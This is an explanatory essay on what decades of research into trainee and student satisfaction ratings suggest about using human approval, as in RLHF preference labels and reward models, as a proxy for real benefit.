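# What trainee satisfaction ratings reveal about human preference labels as reward signals

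## How courses are rated and how reward models are trained

Organizations use training evaluation to find out whether a course achieved what they wanted from it. The most common method is a short form that trainees fill in at the end. Their answers, called reaction ratings, are judgments about the course itself, such as whether they enjoyed it and whether they expect to use it. Reward modeling is a much newer practice from artificial intelligence. Developers show people two outputs from a language model (a program that writes text), record which one each person prefers, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. They then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

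Both practices use approval as a proxy for the outcome people want because approval is cheaper or quicker to measure. Researchers who study training courses have spent decades checking this proxy against test scores and job performance. It is still unclear how much of what they found applies to reward models.

### Four ways to judge a course

Most trainers sort their evaluations by a scheme that Donald Kirkpatrick developed at the University of Wisconsin. Kirkpatrick (2010), in *The Four Levels Are Still Relevant*, traced it to his doctoral dissertation of 1954. In 1959 the editor of a training journal asked him for an article on evaluation, and Kirkpatrick offered four: one each on reaction, learning, behavior and results. The division was not wholly his own, since he had cited four corresponding questions by Raymond Katzell in an article of 1956. The name wasn't his either. In an interview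 with the trade association ATD (the Association for Talent Development, formerly ASTD), ATD's *The Long View*, Kirkpatrick said that he had never spoken of levels or a model. His readers did that. The levels are:

- **Reaction (Level 1).** What trainees thought of the course. In Kirkpatrick's *Techniques for Evaluating Training Programs* (1960) the definition is simply how well they liked it. Later researchers separate liking ratings from usefulness ratings, which concern how much the training will help on the job.
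- **Learning (Level 2).** Knowledge or skill that trainees show on a test or in a demonstration.
- **Behavior (Level 3).** What trainees do with it at work. Researchers usually call this transfer.
- **Results (Level 4).** What the organization gets out of it, for example higher productivity, lower costs or happier customers.

A trainee can show a skill in a course without ever using it on the job, so learning has to be distinguished from transfer. *A Meta-Analysis of the Relations Among Training Criteria* (Alliger, Tannenbaum and colleagues, 1998), a report for the US Air Force, counted as learning any role plays and other exercises inside the course, which show what a trainee can do. It counted only performance on the job as transfer.

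Kirkpatrick's article on behavior, *Techniques For Evaluating Training Programs* (1960), describes a foreman who would have passed a Level 2 evaluation but failed a Level 3 one. In 1949, Kirkpatrick sat through a week-long course on human relations for foremen. One of them, Herman, had every answer, and Kirkpatrick thought he would like to work for such a man. Kirkpatrick's cousin did work for Herman, and reported that he might know all the principles but certainly didn't practice them, and had little consideration for the people under him.

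### What trainees fill in

Kirkpatrick published the four-question form that trainees completed after each session of an ASTD summer institute. Trainees indicated whether the subject was pertinent to their needs and interests (no, to some extent, or very much so) and whether the session had too much lecture, too much discussion, or the right balance. They rated the leader from excellent to poor on seven points, such as stating objectives, keeping the session alive and staying friendly, and then overall. Finally, they said what would have made the session more effective.

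The seven points came before the overall rating because staff at Wisconsin's Management Institute, who had collected such ratings for more than ten years, often thought them unfair. Some leaders got very high marks for their personality, while others got low marks for lacking it, even though the staff judged their material more practical and helpful. The institute therefore had the program coordinator rate each leader as well. At the 1959 summer institute, the coordinator's rating was usually close to the group's, but sometimes the two differed widely.

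A second form in the same article, used by the meat company Oscar Mayer, has a different weakness. The company asked employees about seven university programs it had sent them to and got 29 questionnaires back. All 29 respondents ticked "very well organized and helpful", the best of three options, so the ratings couldn't help the company choose between programs.

Modern forms ask somewhat different questions. In its *Recommended Training Effectiveness Questions for Postcourse Evaluations User Guide* (2019), CDC, the US public health agency, recommends asking trainees to rate their knowledge of the topic before and after the course, on a five-step scale from "not at all" to "extremely knowledgeable". Trainees also rate how relevant the course is to their current work, say whether they will use what they learned (definitely not to definitely yes), and tick whatever they expect to get in the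 way, such as lack of time or an unsupportive supervisor. The agency made the change because evaluations had traditionally focused on satisfaction and the training's reputation, which research had found inadequate for judging effectiveness. It still advises trainers to add objective tests where they can.

### How often trainers go beyond the form

ASTD's annual data for 1994 to 1996, which Alliger and colleagues cite, give both the share of courses that companies evaluated at each level and the share of companies that used each level. More recent surveys count organizations. ATD's *L&D's Struggle With Learning Evaluation* (2019) surveyed 779 training professionals, and ATD's *The Future of Evaluating Learning and Measuring Impact* (2025) surveyed 277 between November 2024 and January 2025.

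| Level | Courses, 1994–96 | Companies, 1994–96 | Organizations, 2019 | Organizations, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction | over 90% | all | about 80% | 93% |
| Learning | about a third | 80–90% | about 80% | 70% |
| Behavior | about 10% | 60–80% | 54% | 42% |
| Results | almost none | 30–45% | 38% | not reported |

The first column is the most informative, because a company can count as a user of Level 3 if it follows up a single program at work, even if it only hands out forms in its other courses. The latest survey asked whether organizations collected each kind of data on *any* of their programs, so its 42% is comparable to the 60–80% of companies in the 1990s, not to the 10% of courses. Even then, the apparent decline may not be real, because the samples and the wording differ. In every column, reactions are measured most often or tie for first, and use falls steeply after learning.

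The effort required explains much of this. Kirkpatrick wrote in 1960 that nearly all training directors measured reactions because it was so easy. To study behavior, he recommended appraising performance before the course and again at least three months after it, with ratings from the trainee and the trainee's superiors, subordinates and peers. He also recommended a control group of people who hadn't taken the course. He admitted that few training directors had the skill and time for this. Organizations still face such obstacles. Among those in the 2025 survey that evaluate their programs, 54% called isolating the effect of training a major challenge, 51% named lack of staff and time, and 42% named lack of access to the data.

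Trainers also have a good reason to ask people whether they liked a course. Kirkpatrick defended reaction forms, nicknamed "smile sheets" in the trade, as a measure of customer satisfaction, and noted that a plant manager might cancel a program because one superintendent had called it "for the birds". Alliger and colleagues add that liking may affect later attendance and funding. For these purposes, satisfaction is what trainers want to measure, and a liking rating measures it directly. The rating becomes a proxy when someone treats it as a sign that the training worked. Alliger and colleagues list interest in making that inference among the known facts of the field, though Kirkpatrick had warned from the start that very favorable reactions did not guarantee that anyone had learned anything.

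### From two answers to a score

The standard way of training a language model on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it at OpenAI to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They worked in three steps:

1. Forty contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, on about 13,000 prompts (the requests that users type in).
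2. The contractors ranked different answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. The team trained a reward model to predict which answer the contractors would prefer.
3. The team trained the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, on another 31,000 prompts.

The third step used no human labels. The reward model's prediction of what a labeler would choose took the place of a labeler.

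*Lecture 2* of the researcher Nathan Lambert's course on the subject illustrates the second step with a prompt that asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. Answer A explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Answer B says the color comes from light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". The labeler picks A, and that choice is the preference label. Some interfaces instead offer a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", or ask for a rating of a single answer. Picking one of two answers gives only a relative label. As Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, both answers may be wrong, and the chosen one is just the better of the two.

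To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing the strengths as e^a and e^b, where a and b are scores that can take any value, gives

P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

This is the logistic function of the score difference a − b. At a difference of 0 the chance is 50%, at 1 it is 73%, and at 3 it is 95%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 1 and 0 give the same chance as scores of 101 and 100.

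Developers fit the scores by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. Suppose ten labelers compare A with B, and eight prefer A. The loss is the sum, over all ten labels, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the labeler's choice. Lower is better. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the loss is 5.13. If it is 3 higher, the loss rises to 6.49, because the two votes for B become very improbable. The loss reaches its minimum of 5.00 at a difference of ln 4, or about 1.39, where the formula gives A a probability of 80%, equal to its share of the votes.

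In practice the reward model is a language model whose last layer outputs one number, and it is trained to fit tens of thousands of comparisons at once. This lets it score answers nobody has labeled. As in the example, the score estimates how readily labelers would choose the answer.

In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers maximize the average score minus a penalty, which is β times how far the model has drifted from the one they started with. Suppose the starting model writes only answers A and B, each half the time. With β at 1, the model that maximizes this quantity writes A four times as often as B, which matches the labelers' eight votes to two. With β at 0.5, the ratio is 16 to 1. With β at 0.1, it is about a million to 1, so B almost never appears, even though a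 fifth of the labelers preferred it.

Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the preference data (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), but they rely on the same labels.

Labelers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model, which was trained with RLHF, to those of GPT-3 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3. In Kirkpatrick's terms these are Level 1 results, because labelers' approval was used both to train the model and to grade it. Ouyang and colleagues also ran tests that didn't depend on approval. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

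### Hired labelers and users who click

OpenAI's contractors had passed a screening test, and they judged answers to prompts that mostly came from other people. Ouyang and colleagues state that the result reflects the preferences of a specific group, mainly their labelers and researchers, and not any broader notion of human values. This labor also costs more than a form at the end of a course. Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract for preference data at about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks.

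The other source is the people who use the product. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model at Meta on the heart emoji that users of its chatbot can attach to a message. They object that hired annotators, working from guidelines, express preferences that researchers have defined. However, users give hearts to only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. Hearts are more common in certain kinds of conversation, such as emotional bonding with the AI and personal writing, and users often give one as a friendly way of ending a chat. They seldom give one to an appropriate refusal. Because users don't compare two answers when they give a heart, the reward model estimates the probability that a single message will get one.

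The user is more like the trainee than the hired labeler is, because the user and the trainee both rate something meant for their own needs. The labeler is more like the coordinator whom Kirkpatrick's institute asked for a second opinion.

In 2026, developers use preference labels from people, mostly hired professionals, alongside preferences generated by AI models and automatic checks of whether an answer is correct. Human labels remain central for qualities that no one can write down as a rule. The exact balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is not public.

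### What a correlation means

Much of the evidence about both practices is reported as a correlation coefficient, r, which measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together across a group. The two quantities might be each trainee's course rating and test score. The coefficient ranges from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means that the paired measurements form a rising straight line when plotted, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relation. When r is negative, high values of one quantity tend to go with low values of the other.

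One way to picture the values in between is to count how many of every 100 trainees in the upper half on ratings are also in the upper half on the test. With no relation, the count would be 50. If both measures follow the usual bell curve, it is 53 at r = .10, 60 at r = .30 and 90 at r = .95.

Han and colleagues tested ten versions of Meta's chatbot. For each version, they computed the average score their reward model gave it on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts and measured how the rate of hearts changed when real users tried it. The two measures had a correlation of .95. This is impressive as a forecast, but both measures track approval, so the correlation doesn't show whether the answers left users better off. Meta also hadn't trained any of the ten versions directly to earn hearts, so the result doesn't establish what would happen to a version trained that way.

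## How liking, judged usefulness, learning and transfer correlate

The correlation of .95 that Han and colleagues reported is between two measures of approval. Training researchers have found far lower correlations between approval and either test scores or performance at work. In the fullest review of these correlations, no average is above .26. Ratings of how useful a course will be predict trainees' later work only weakly, but better than ratings of how much they liked the course and roughly as well as test scores do.

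### A question for each measure

Suppose a company runs a course on handling hazardous materials. To measure liking, usefulness, learning and transfer, it would have to ask different questions:

- Liking: "How much did you enjoy this course?"
- Usefulness: "Was the training of practical value?", an example from Alliger and colleagues.
- Learning: "Which of these four chemicals must never share a cabinet with bleach?" The company could also stage a mock spill.
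- Transfer: "How often does this person label containers correctly?", a question for the supervisor three months later.

Researchers often measure transfer by asking the trainees themselves. *Training Transfer* (2022), a research summary from the Quality Improvement Center for Workforce Development (QIC-WD), lists self-reports of how often people use a skill and how effective it has been as the most common methods. One item of the second kind is "I can accomplish job tasks better by using what I learned in training". Other studies use supervisors' ratings, work samples or counts of output.

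### Correlations from 34 studies

People who use Kirkpatrick's four levels often believe that trainees who like a course learn more from it, and that those who learn more go on to do better work. Alliger and Janak (1989), in *Kirkpatrick's Levels of Training Criteria*, identified three assumptions behind this view: that each level gives more information than the one below it, that each level causes the next, and that all the levels correlate positively. They found 26 correlations, from 12 studies, that bore on the last two assumptions. The correlations were modest, and those between reactions and learning were too low for a reaction form to replace a test of learning.

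Alliger and four other colleagues then searched more widely. They went through 16 journals by hand, searched psychology, education and dissertation databases, and asked researchers for unpublished work. They found 34 studies with 111 correlations, whose trainees included life insurance agents, military recruits and people learning computer software. The total is small for so broad a search, partly because many researchers measured several levels but never published the correlations between them.

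The team coded each reaction scale as liking, usefulness, or a mixture if the original study had merged both kinds of question into one score. They coded each learning measure as knowledge tested right after the course, knowledge tested later, or skill demonstrated within the course. Most of the knowledge tests were traditional, such as multiple choice. The team then averaged the correlations for each pair of measures, giving larger samples more weight. The table shows these averages, with the number of correlations behind each in brackets.

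| Measure | Knowledge test right after | Skill demonstration | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking | .02 (11) | .03 (9) | .07 (6) |
| Usefulness | .26 (6) | .03 (3) | .18 (3) |
| Liking and usefulness mixed | .14 (6) | .12 (8) | .21 (9) |
| Knowledge test right after | – | .18 (13) | .11 (16) |
| Knowledge test later | .35 (2) | .14 (2) | .08 (4) |
| Skill demonstration | .18 (13) | – | .18 (7) |

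The correlations in the liking row are all close to zero. Usefulness ratings correlate more strongly than liking with knowledge and transfer, but not with skill demonstrations. The table omits results for the organization because only three studies had any correlation involving them.

An average correlation of .02 means that people who enjoyed their training more scored about the same on the test as people who enjoyed it less. Because these figures compare trainees with one another, they don't show whether better-liked teachers or methods produce more learning.

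Across three studies, liking and usefulness ratings correlated .34 on average, but the correlations ranged from .19 to .64. In *An Examination of the Structure and Nomological Network of Trainee Reactions*, Brown (2005) found that enjoyment and relevance are distinct parts of a reaction, and that overall satisfaction accounts for the link between them. So a usefulness rating probably partly reflects general satisfaction with the course.

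The row for mixed scales gives a rough check on how far to trust small differences in the table. If a scale adds a liking score and a usefulness score, and the two correlate .34, its correlation with transfer should be (.07 + .18) / √(2 + 2 × .34), or .15, but the actual average is .21. The same formula predicts .04 for skill demonstrations, where the actual average is .12, and .17 for knowledge tests, where it is .14. The rows come from different studies, which alone may shift an average by several hundredths.

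Some of the low correlations may also arise because the two measures cover different things. For example, a test may cover the storage of solvents while the supervisor rates the employee's work as a whole. Alliger and colleagues therefore judged how closely each measure matched the course content. The average correlation was .16 when both measures matched it closely and .04 when only one did, a statistically significant difference. However, most of the measures that did not match it closely were reaction ratings, so this comparison partly repeats the one between reactions and tests.

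### Which of two trainees does better

It helps to put these correlations into the same form as most preference labels, a comparison of two. Pick two trainees at random. How often is the one who liked the course more also the one who does better at work? If both measures follow the bell curve, the answer is

P = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

with the arcsine in radians.

To see why, let U be the difference between the two trainees' ratings and V the difference between their outcomes, both scaled to a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. These differences correlate at r, just as the ratings and outcomes do, so V equals rU + √(1 − r²) × W, where W is a third bell-curve quantity unrelated to U. The point with coordinates (U, W) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. U is positive in one half of the plane and V in another, tilted against the first. The two halves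 overlap in a wedge with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r), and an equal wedge on the opposite side contains the points where both differences are negative. Together the wedges fill (π + 2 arcsin(r)) / 2π of the circle, which simplifies to the formula.

At r = .07, the trainee in a random pair who liked the course more is also the better performer 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For judged usefulness, at r = .18, the figure is 56%. These percentages assume that ratings follow a bell curve, but real ratings are less regular. When most trainees tick the top box, as all 29 did at Oscar Mayer, many pairs tie, and their ratings give no basis for picking the better performer.

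Could liking matter more than this, with noisy measurement hiding it? Researchers describe the noise in a measure by its reliability, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the measure gives consistent results. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Alliger and colleagues found average reliabilities of .82 for liking ratings and .86 for transfer measures, so the corrected figure is

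.07 / √(.82 × .86) = .07 / .84 ≈ .08

The next table applies the same correction and the pairwise formula to the other measures.

| Measure | Reliability | r with transfer | Pairs right in 100 | Corrected r | Pairs right in 100, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking | .82 | .07 | 52 | .08 | 53 |
| Usefulness | .86 | .18 | 56 | .21 | 57 |
| Knowledge test right after | .77 | .11 | 54 | .14 | 54 |
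| Skill demonstration | .85 | .18 | 56 | .21 | 57 |

For unreliable measurement to reduce a true correlation of .30 to .07, both measures would need reliabilities of about .23, and none in the data is that low. But correcting for unreliability only adjusts for inconsistent ratings. It doesn't adjust for ratings that bunch at the top of the scale, which also lowers a correlation, or for supervisor ratings that are consistent but wrong.

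### Why usefulness ratings keep up with tests

Alliger and colleagues expected usefulness ratings to correlate more strongly with transfer than liking ratings did. They didn't expect usefulness ratings to have a higher average correlation with transfer (.18) than knowledge tests, whether trainees took the test right after the course (.11) or later (.08). Skill demonstrations had the same average correlation as usefulness ratings. Yet *Effectiveness of Training in Organizations* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 2003) cites this meta-analysis as evidence that reactions are unrelated to the other criteria. Winston Bennett co-wrote both papers.

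Alliger and colleagues' explanation is that trainees know the job they are going back to. To use a skill at work, a person must learn it and get the chance to use it, and a test measures only the learning. An employee who does well on the hazardous-materials test may know that the supervisor never allows time for the labeling procedure. That knowledge can lower the employee's rating of the training's usefulness but not the test score. Consistent with this explanation, QIC-WD lists support from supervisors and peers among the factors associated with more transfer. It also distinguishes what trainees can do when prompted from what they do when nobody is checking, and a test at the end of a course is closer to measuring the first.

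Alliger and colleagues also cite research showing that attitudes predict behavior better when the question is about that behavior. Asking people whether a course will help them do their job is closer to the outcome than asking whether they enjoyed it.

The averages give this account some support. If people rated a course as useful only because they had learned a lot from it, and only that learning improved their work, the correlation between usefulness and transfer would be about .26 × .11, or .03. The observed correlation is six times that, so usefulness ratings seem to contain information about later work that knowledge tests don't capture. By the standard formula for combining two predictors, a usefulness rating and a knowledge test together would correlate .19 with transfer, barely more than the rating alone. A usefulness rating and a skill demonstration would do better because the two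 hardly correlate. Together they would correlate about .25 with transfer, enough to order 58 pairs in 100 correctly. These estimates are rough because they combine averages from different studies, and some of those averages come from very few studies.

There are less flattering explanations too. Where the transfer measure is a self-report, people who give high marks by habit will give them on both forms. And performance after a course includes whatever the employee could do before it. If good employees also tend to see the value in training, usefulness ratings will correlate with performance even when the course has changed nothing. (The same problem affects a test that trainees take only at the end.)

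The .18 correlation between usefulness ratings and transfer is an average of only three correlations. The nine for mixed scales average .21, which makes a fluke less likely, but Alliger and colleagues report no test of whether .18 differs from the .11 for knowledge tests by more than chance. The safer conclusion is that knowledge tests have not been shown to predict transfer better than usefulness ratings, rather than that the ratings predict it better.

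### What later reviews changed

In *A Review and Meta-Analysis of the Nomological Network of Trainee Reactions* (2008), Sitzmann, Brown and colleagues found that liking and usefulness ratings did not differ in how they related to learning, whereas the earlier review by Alliger and colleagues found correlations of .02 for liking and .26 for usefulness. According to QIC-WD's *Trainee Reactions* (2022), which summarizes the 2008 review, reactions had only a modest relation to knowledge right after a course and none to knowledge tested later.

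QIC-WD reports that a 2010 meta-analysis by Blume and colleagues also found a gap between the two kinds of rating for transfer, with usefulness ratings modestly related to it and liking ratings unrelated. This meta-analysis may include some of the same studies as Alliger and colleagues', so it isn't a fully independent check. Still, its results fit the workplace-knowledge explanation better than Alliger and colleagues' own table does, because knowing their supervisor should help trainees predict whether they will use a skill but not how they will score on a test.

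Reactions are much better at predicting how trainees feel about the subject afterward. In the analysis by Sitzmann and colleagues, trainees whose ratings were one standard deviation higher had a rise in motivation about half a standard deviation larger (.51). For self-efficacy, which is confidence in one's ability to do the task, the figure was .24. Researchers usually measure both by questionnaire, so part of each correlation may reflect how people tend to answer questionnaires. Motivated and confident trainees tend to transfer more, so liking a course could help people use what they learned, but the .07 correlation between liking and transfer already includes any such benefit.

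The trainer's style correlated most strongly with the ratings, at .66. QIC-WD's examples of a style that trainees like are making eye contact, moving around the room, using people's names and telling jokes. The amount of human interaction came next, at .56. Trainees who were less anxious, or who felt that their employer supported them, also rated courses higher. Reaction forms are therefore fairly consistent, but much of what they measure isn't learning.

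Liking and learning were not clearly linked in a recent school experiment either. In *Self-Efficacy and Favorability Shape Learning from Tutoring Systems and Paper Practice*, Cen, Aleven and colleagues (2026) analyzed data on ninth-graders who practiced one graphing topic with a computer tutor and another on paper, for about 40 minutes each. The students rated statements such as "I like doing math problems with the computer tutor". Students who were one standard deviation more favorable to a format gained .08 of a standard deviation more from it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .49).

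Only 54 of the 97 students had complete enough data for the analysis, and the margin of error, from about −.15 to .30, includes both the .02 and the .26 in the earlier table. Cen and colleagues found that among students who began with little confidence, those who liked the tutor more gained more from it, while those who liked paper practice less gained more from that. They suggest that students who disliked working on paper may have tried harder or asked for help, but they didn't measure either. The students also gave their opinions after the final test. These opinions were not significantly linked to the test scores, though with so few students the analysis could easily have missed a link.

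### Similar effects at every level

Arthur and colleagues averaged 397 effects of workplace training from 162 sources and found effects of 0.60 for reactions, 0.63 for learning, 0.62 for behavior at work and 0.62 for results. These are values of d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, so a d of 0.6 for learning means that trained people scored an average of 0.6 standard deviations above the comparison group. These similar effects seem to conflict with the low correlations above, because if training raises all four measures by the same amount, one might expect people who are high on one to be high on the others.

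That doesn't follow, because d compares group averages, while a correlation compares the people within a group. For example, suppose four untrained employees score 40, 40, 60 and 60 on a test, and their supervisors rate their work, in the same order, at 40, 60, 40 and 60. Both averages are 50, both standard deviations are 10, and the correlation is zero, since good and bad test-takers are equally likely to do good work. If four otherwise identical employees take a course that raises everyone's test score and work rating by 6 points, the effect is 0.6 on both measures, but the correlation within each group is still zero.

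Real courses don't help everyone equally, but the example shows that we can't tell from equal averages whether one measure can substitute for another. We also learn different things about a single employee from the two kinds of figure. In these averages, having the training is associated with performance 0.62 standard deviations higher. Among trained employees, being one standard deviation more pleased with the training is associated with performance 0.07 standard deviations higher.

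The averages for the different levels match partly by accident, because of which studies went into each. Arthur and colleagues had 234 effects for learning and only 15 for reactions. The reaction average is also odd, because people who haven't taken a course can't rate it. They excluded studies that only measured one group before and after training, so the reaction effects presumably come from comparing one form of training with another. In the 12 cases where the same study measured both reactions and learning, the effects were again close, at 0.59 and 0.61.

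When the same studies measure both learning and behavior, training has a smaller effect on behavior. Across 17 comparisons, with 839 people, the effect was 0.66 on learning and 0.44 on behavior. Grossman and Salas (2011), reviewing research on transfer, treat this drop as further evidence of a gap between what people learn and what they do. Arthur and colleagues think the workplace may be responsible, because people can't show a new skill on the job if they never get a chance to use it.

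## Whether better-liked teaching teaches more

The correlations that Alliger and colleagues averaged bear only on whether trainees who like a course more learn more from it, not on whether the better-liked of two courses teaches more.

Trainees who like a course more can score higher than their classmates even when the better-liked teacher's class scores lower on average. Suppose Ana and Ben teach the same course to different groups. Half of Ana's trainees rate it 5 and score 65 on the exam, and the other half rate it 4 and score 55. Half of Ben's trainees rate it 4 and score 75, and the other half rate it 3 and score 65. In both groups, the trainees who liked the course more scored 10 points higher. But Ana has the higher average rating (4.5 against 3.5) and the lower average score (60 against 70), so a company that chose between them by ratings would pick the worse teacher.

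The second question matters more for reward models, because training on preference labels helps users only if the better-liked of two answers tends to be the better one. That doesn't depend on whether easily pleased users get more out of their answers.

Most of the evidence comes from universities, which teach the same course many times, ask students to rate each teacher, and set exams.

### Parallel sections with the same exam

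A large university course often runs in parallel sections, each with its own teacher. In *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017) describe the ideal study of such a course. The university assigns students to sections at random, every section follows the same outline, students rate their teacher before the final exam, and everyone takes the same exam. If students learn more from higher-rated teachers, sections with higher average ratings should also have higher average exam scores.

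Peter Cohen's *Student Ratings of Instruction and Student Achievement* (1981) gathered 68 studies of this kind, though few met the whole ideal. The average correlation between a section's rating of its instructor and its exam results was .43. If ratings and exam results are both normally distributed, the better-rated of two random sections would also do better on the exam 64% of the time. Cohen concluded that "students do a pretty good job of distinguishing among teachers" by how much they had learned. Research summaries and handbooks for new professors repeated this for decades.

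Uttl and colleagues found that many of the same studies were tiny. More than a third had ten or fewer sections, and some had only five, yet Cohen had given every study the same weight. In a study of five sections, a correlation has to reach .88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The threshold is .63 with ten sections, .36 with thirty, and .20 with a hundred. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will tend to overestimate the correlation. In Cohen's collection, correlations were smaller in studies with more sections, and a few of the small studies had correlations above .90, which Uttl and colleagues call impossibly high.

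They corrected for this by averaging only the studies with at least 30 sections, then only the six largest, and finally by extrapolating the trend to a hypothetical study of unlimited size. All three methods gave .27, which is well below .43 but clearly above zero. The 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) was .10 to .42.

Uttl and colleagues then did their own search and found 97 studies in 51 articles. The average correlation was .23, or .12 after the correction for small studies. They report "no significant correlations" in their abstract, but the interval around .12 runs from .03 to .21, which excludes zero. They base their case for zero on the 34 studies that took account of students' earlier grades or ability, where the average was .16 before the correction and −.06 after it. These controls matter because universities rarely assign students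 to sections at random. If abler students tend to sign up for popular teachers, those teachers' sections will score well regardless of how well they are taught.

| Studies | r | Better-rated section also scores higher, per 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's collection, as first averaged | .43 | 64 |
| Cohen's collection, corrected for small studies | .27 | 59 |
| All 97 studies | .23 | 57 |
| All 97 studies, corrected | .12 | 54 |
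| 34 studies that allow for prior ability | .16 | 55 |
| 34 studies that allow for prior ability, corrected | −.06 | 48 |

The last row is less certain than the others. Uttl and colleagues ran two tests of whether small studies had distorted the average of these 34, and only one was significant (p = .003, against p = .11 for the other), so the evidence for correcting the average is mixed. The corrected average also depends on the method, and is .08 instead of −.06 when only studies with at least 30 sections are included. Without two extreme results (correlations of −.94 from eight sections of macroeconomics and −.75 from twelve sections of calculus), the uncorrected average is .20, with an interval that excludes zero, but the corrected average is still −.05.

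Most of the correlations in Cohen's collection were not statistically significant but were reported anyway, which weakens the case for publication bias. Small studies may also have differed from large ones in other ways, such as how closely the exam matched the teaching. Still, the largest university studies are hard to reconcile with Cohen's figure. Three from 2007, with 85, 119 and 190 sections of economics courses, found correlations of −.09, −.26 and .04. The data are compatible with a weak positive relation or none, but not with one strong enough to identify the better teacher at all reliably.

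For workplace training, the most relevant studies may be two from 1956 on military training, one of them on a hydraulics course. They had 89 and 106 sections, more than any other study in Cohen's collection, so the small-sample problem hardly applies to them. They found correlations of .19 and .40, which average about .31 when weighted by size. Uttl and colleagues excluded both because military training is so unlike university teaching. That is reasonable in a review of professors' ratings, but a company's courses may have more in common with a hydraulics course than with a semester of macroeconomics. Two studies from the 1950s are weak evidence for any conclusion, but they are a reason not to assume that the university estimate of zero applies to workplace training.

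### Critics and defenders of ratings

Clayson (2009), in *Student Evaluations Of Teaching*, had already questioned Cohen's figure. The average correlation across 42 studies was .33 when each study counted equally, but only .13, which was not statistically significant, when studies with more sections counted for more. Clayson concluded that a small average relation exists, but that it doesn't hold for all teachers, subjects or levels, and that it weakens the more objectively researchers measure learning.

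Uttl and colleagues reject Clayson's calculation even though it supports their side. They say the .13 is meaningless because Clayson entered Cohen's entire review as if it were one study with 35 sections. When they removed that entry and another ineligible study and corrected for small samples, they got a correlation of .06. In a later book chapter, Clayson allows that ratings and learning may once have been related but puts the correlation in current research at essentially zero.

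The best-known replies come from the IDEA Center, a nonprofit that sells a rating system to universities. Benton and Ryalls (2016), in *Challenging Misconceptions About Student Ratings of Instruction*, argue that students can give useful feedback because they repeatedly see what happens in the classroom. They recommend using ratings as one of many sources for evaluating teaching. This claim is weaker than Cohen's, and much of it holds even if the correlation between ratings and learning is near zero. Students can report whether a teacher turned up on time or returned their work, even if they can't tell how much they learned. Uttl and colleagues say that nobody disputes using ratings as feedback for teachers. They object to using them as a measure of effectiveness in decisions about hiring, firing and pay.

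Uttl's group also examined whether commercial interests shaped the evidence. *Conflict of interest explains the size of student evaluation of teaching* identifies several researchers who published parallel-section studies and had founded or worked for organizations that sold rating systems. Three of them, John Centra, Peter Frey and Herbert Marsh, account for 15 of the listed studies. Their correlations range from .18 to .91, with a median of .60, far above the average for the whole collection. But 12 of the 15 studies had 13 or fewer sections, so it is hard to separate the effect of the researchers' interests from that of small samples. Either is a reason to give these studies less weight.

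### Results in later courses

All of these studies judge teaching by an exam at the end of the same course. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Scott Carrell and James West (2010) followed students into later courses, using records of about 10,500 students who attended the US Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. The academy is unusually well suited to this because it assigns students at random to professors in its core courses, uses the same syllabus and exams for all sections of a course, and requires students to take further courses that build on the first. Even students who had a bad experience in introductory calculus must take the next math course, so the later results aren't limited to students who chose to continue.

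Carrell and West estimated each professor's effect on students' results in the introductory course and, separately, in the courses that followed. Professors whose students did well in the introductory course got better ratings, which agrees with Cohen. But students of better-rated professors tended to do worse in the later courses. Less experienced professors tended to raise scores in their own course, whereas more experienced and better qualified ones did more to improve later performance.

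A university that relied on either the ratings or the final exam could therefore reward the wrong professors. All students took the same exam and were randomly assigned to sections, so the usual objections to parallel-section studies don't explain the reversal.

*Judging the Credibility of Quantitative Student Ratings of Instruction Research* (Benton and Li, 2019), also from the IDEA Center, criticizes how Carrell and West introduce their study. Carrell and West state that teachers can raise their ratings by inflating grades or cutting academic content. Benton and Li point out that Carrell and West cite no evidence for this and, in their view, never test it. They wonder whether the aim was to assess a method of measuring teachers' effects or to attack student ratings. The criticism is fair, since the study doesn't observe professors changing their behavior to please students. But it doesn't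 affect the finding, which depends on the random assignment and the later grades, not on why some professors had higher ratings.

Michela Braga, Marco Paccagnella and Michele Pellizzari (2014), in *Evaluating Students' Evaluations of Professors*, found much the same at Bocconi University in Milan, which had randomly assigned students to classes in compulsory courses, mostly in economics, management and law-related subjects. Braga and colleagues measured teachers' effectiveness by their students' performance in later coursework. Teachers who were more effective by this measure got lower ratings, though ratings were more in line with measured effectiveness in classes with many high-ability students. The weather also affected the ratings, which suggests that they didn't measure only teaching.

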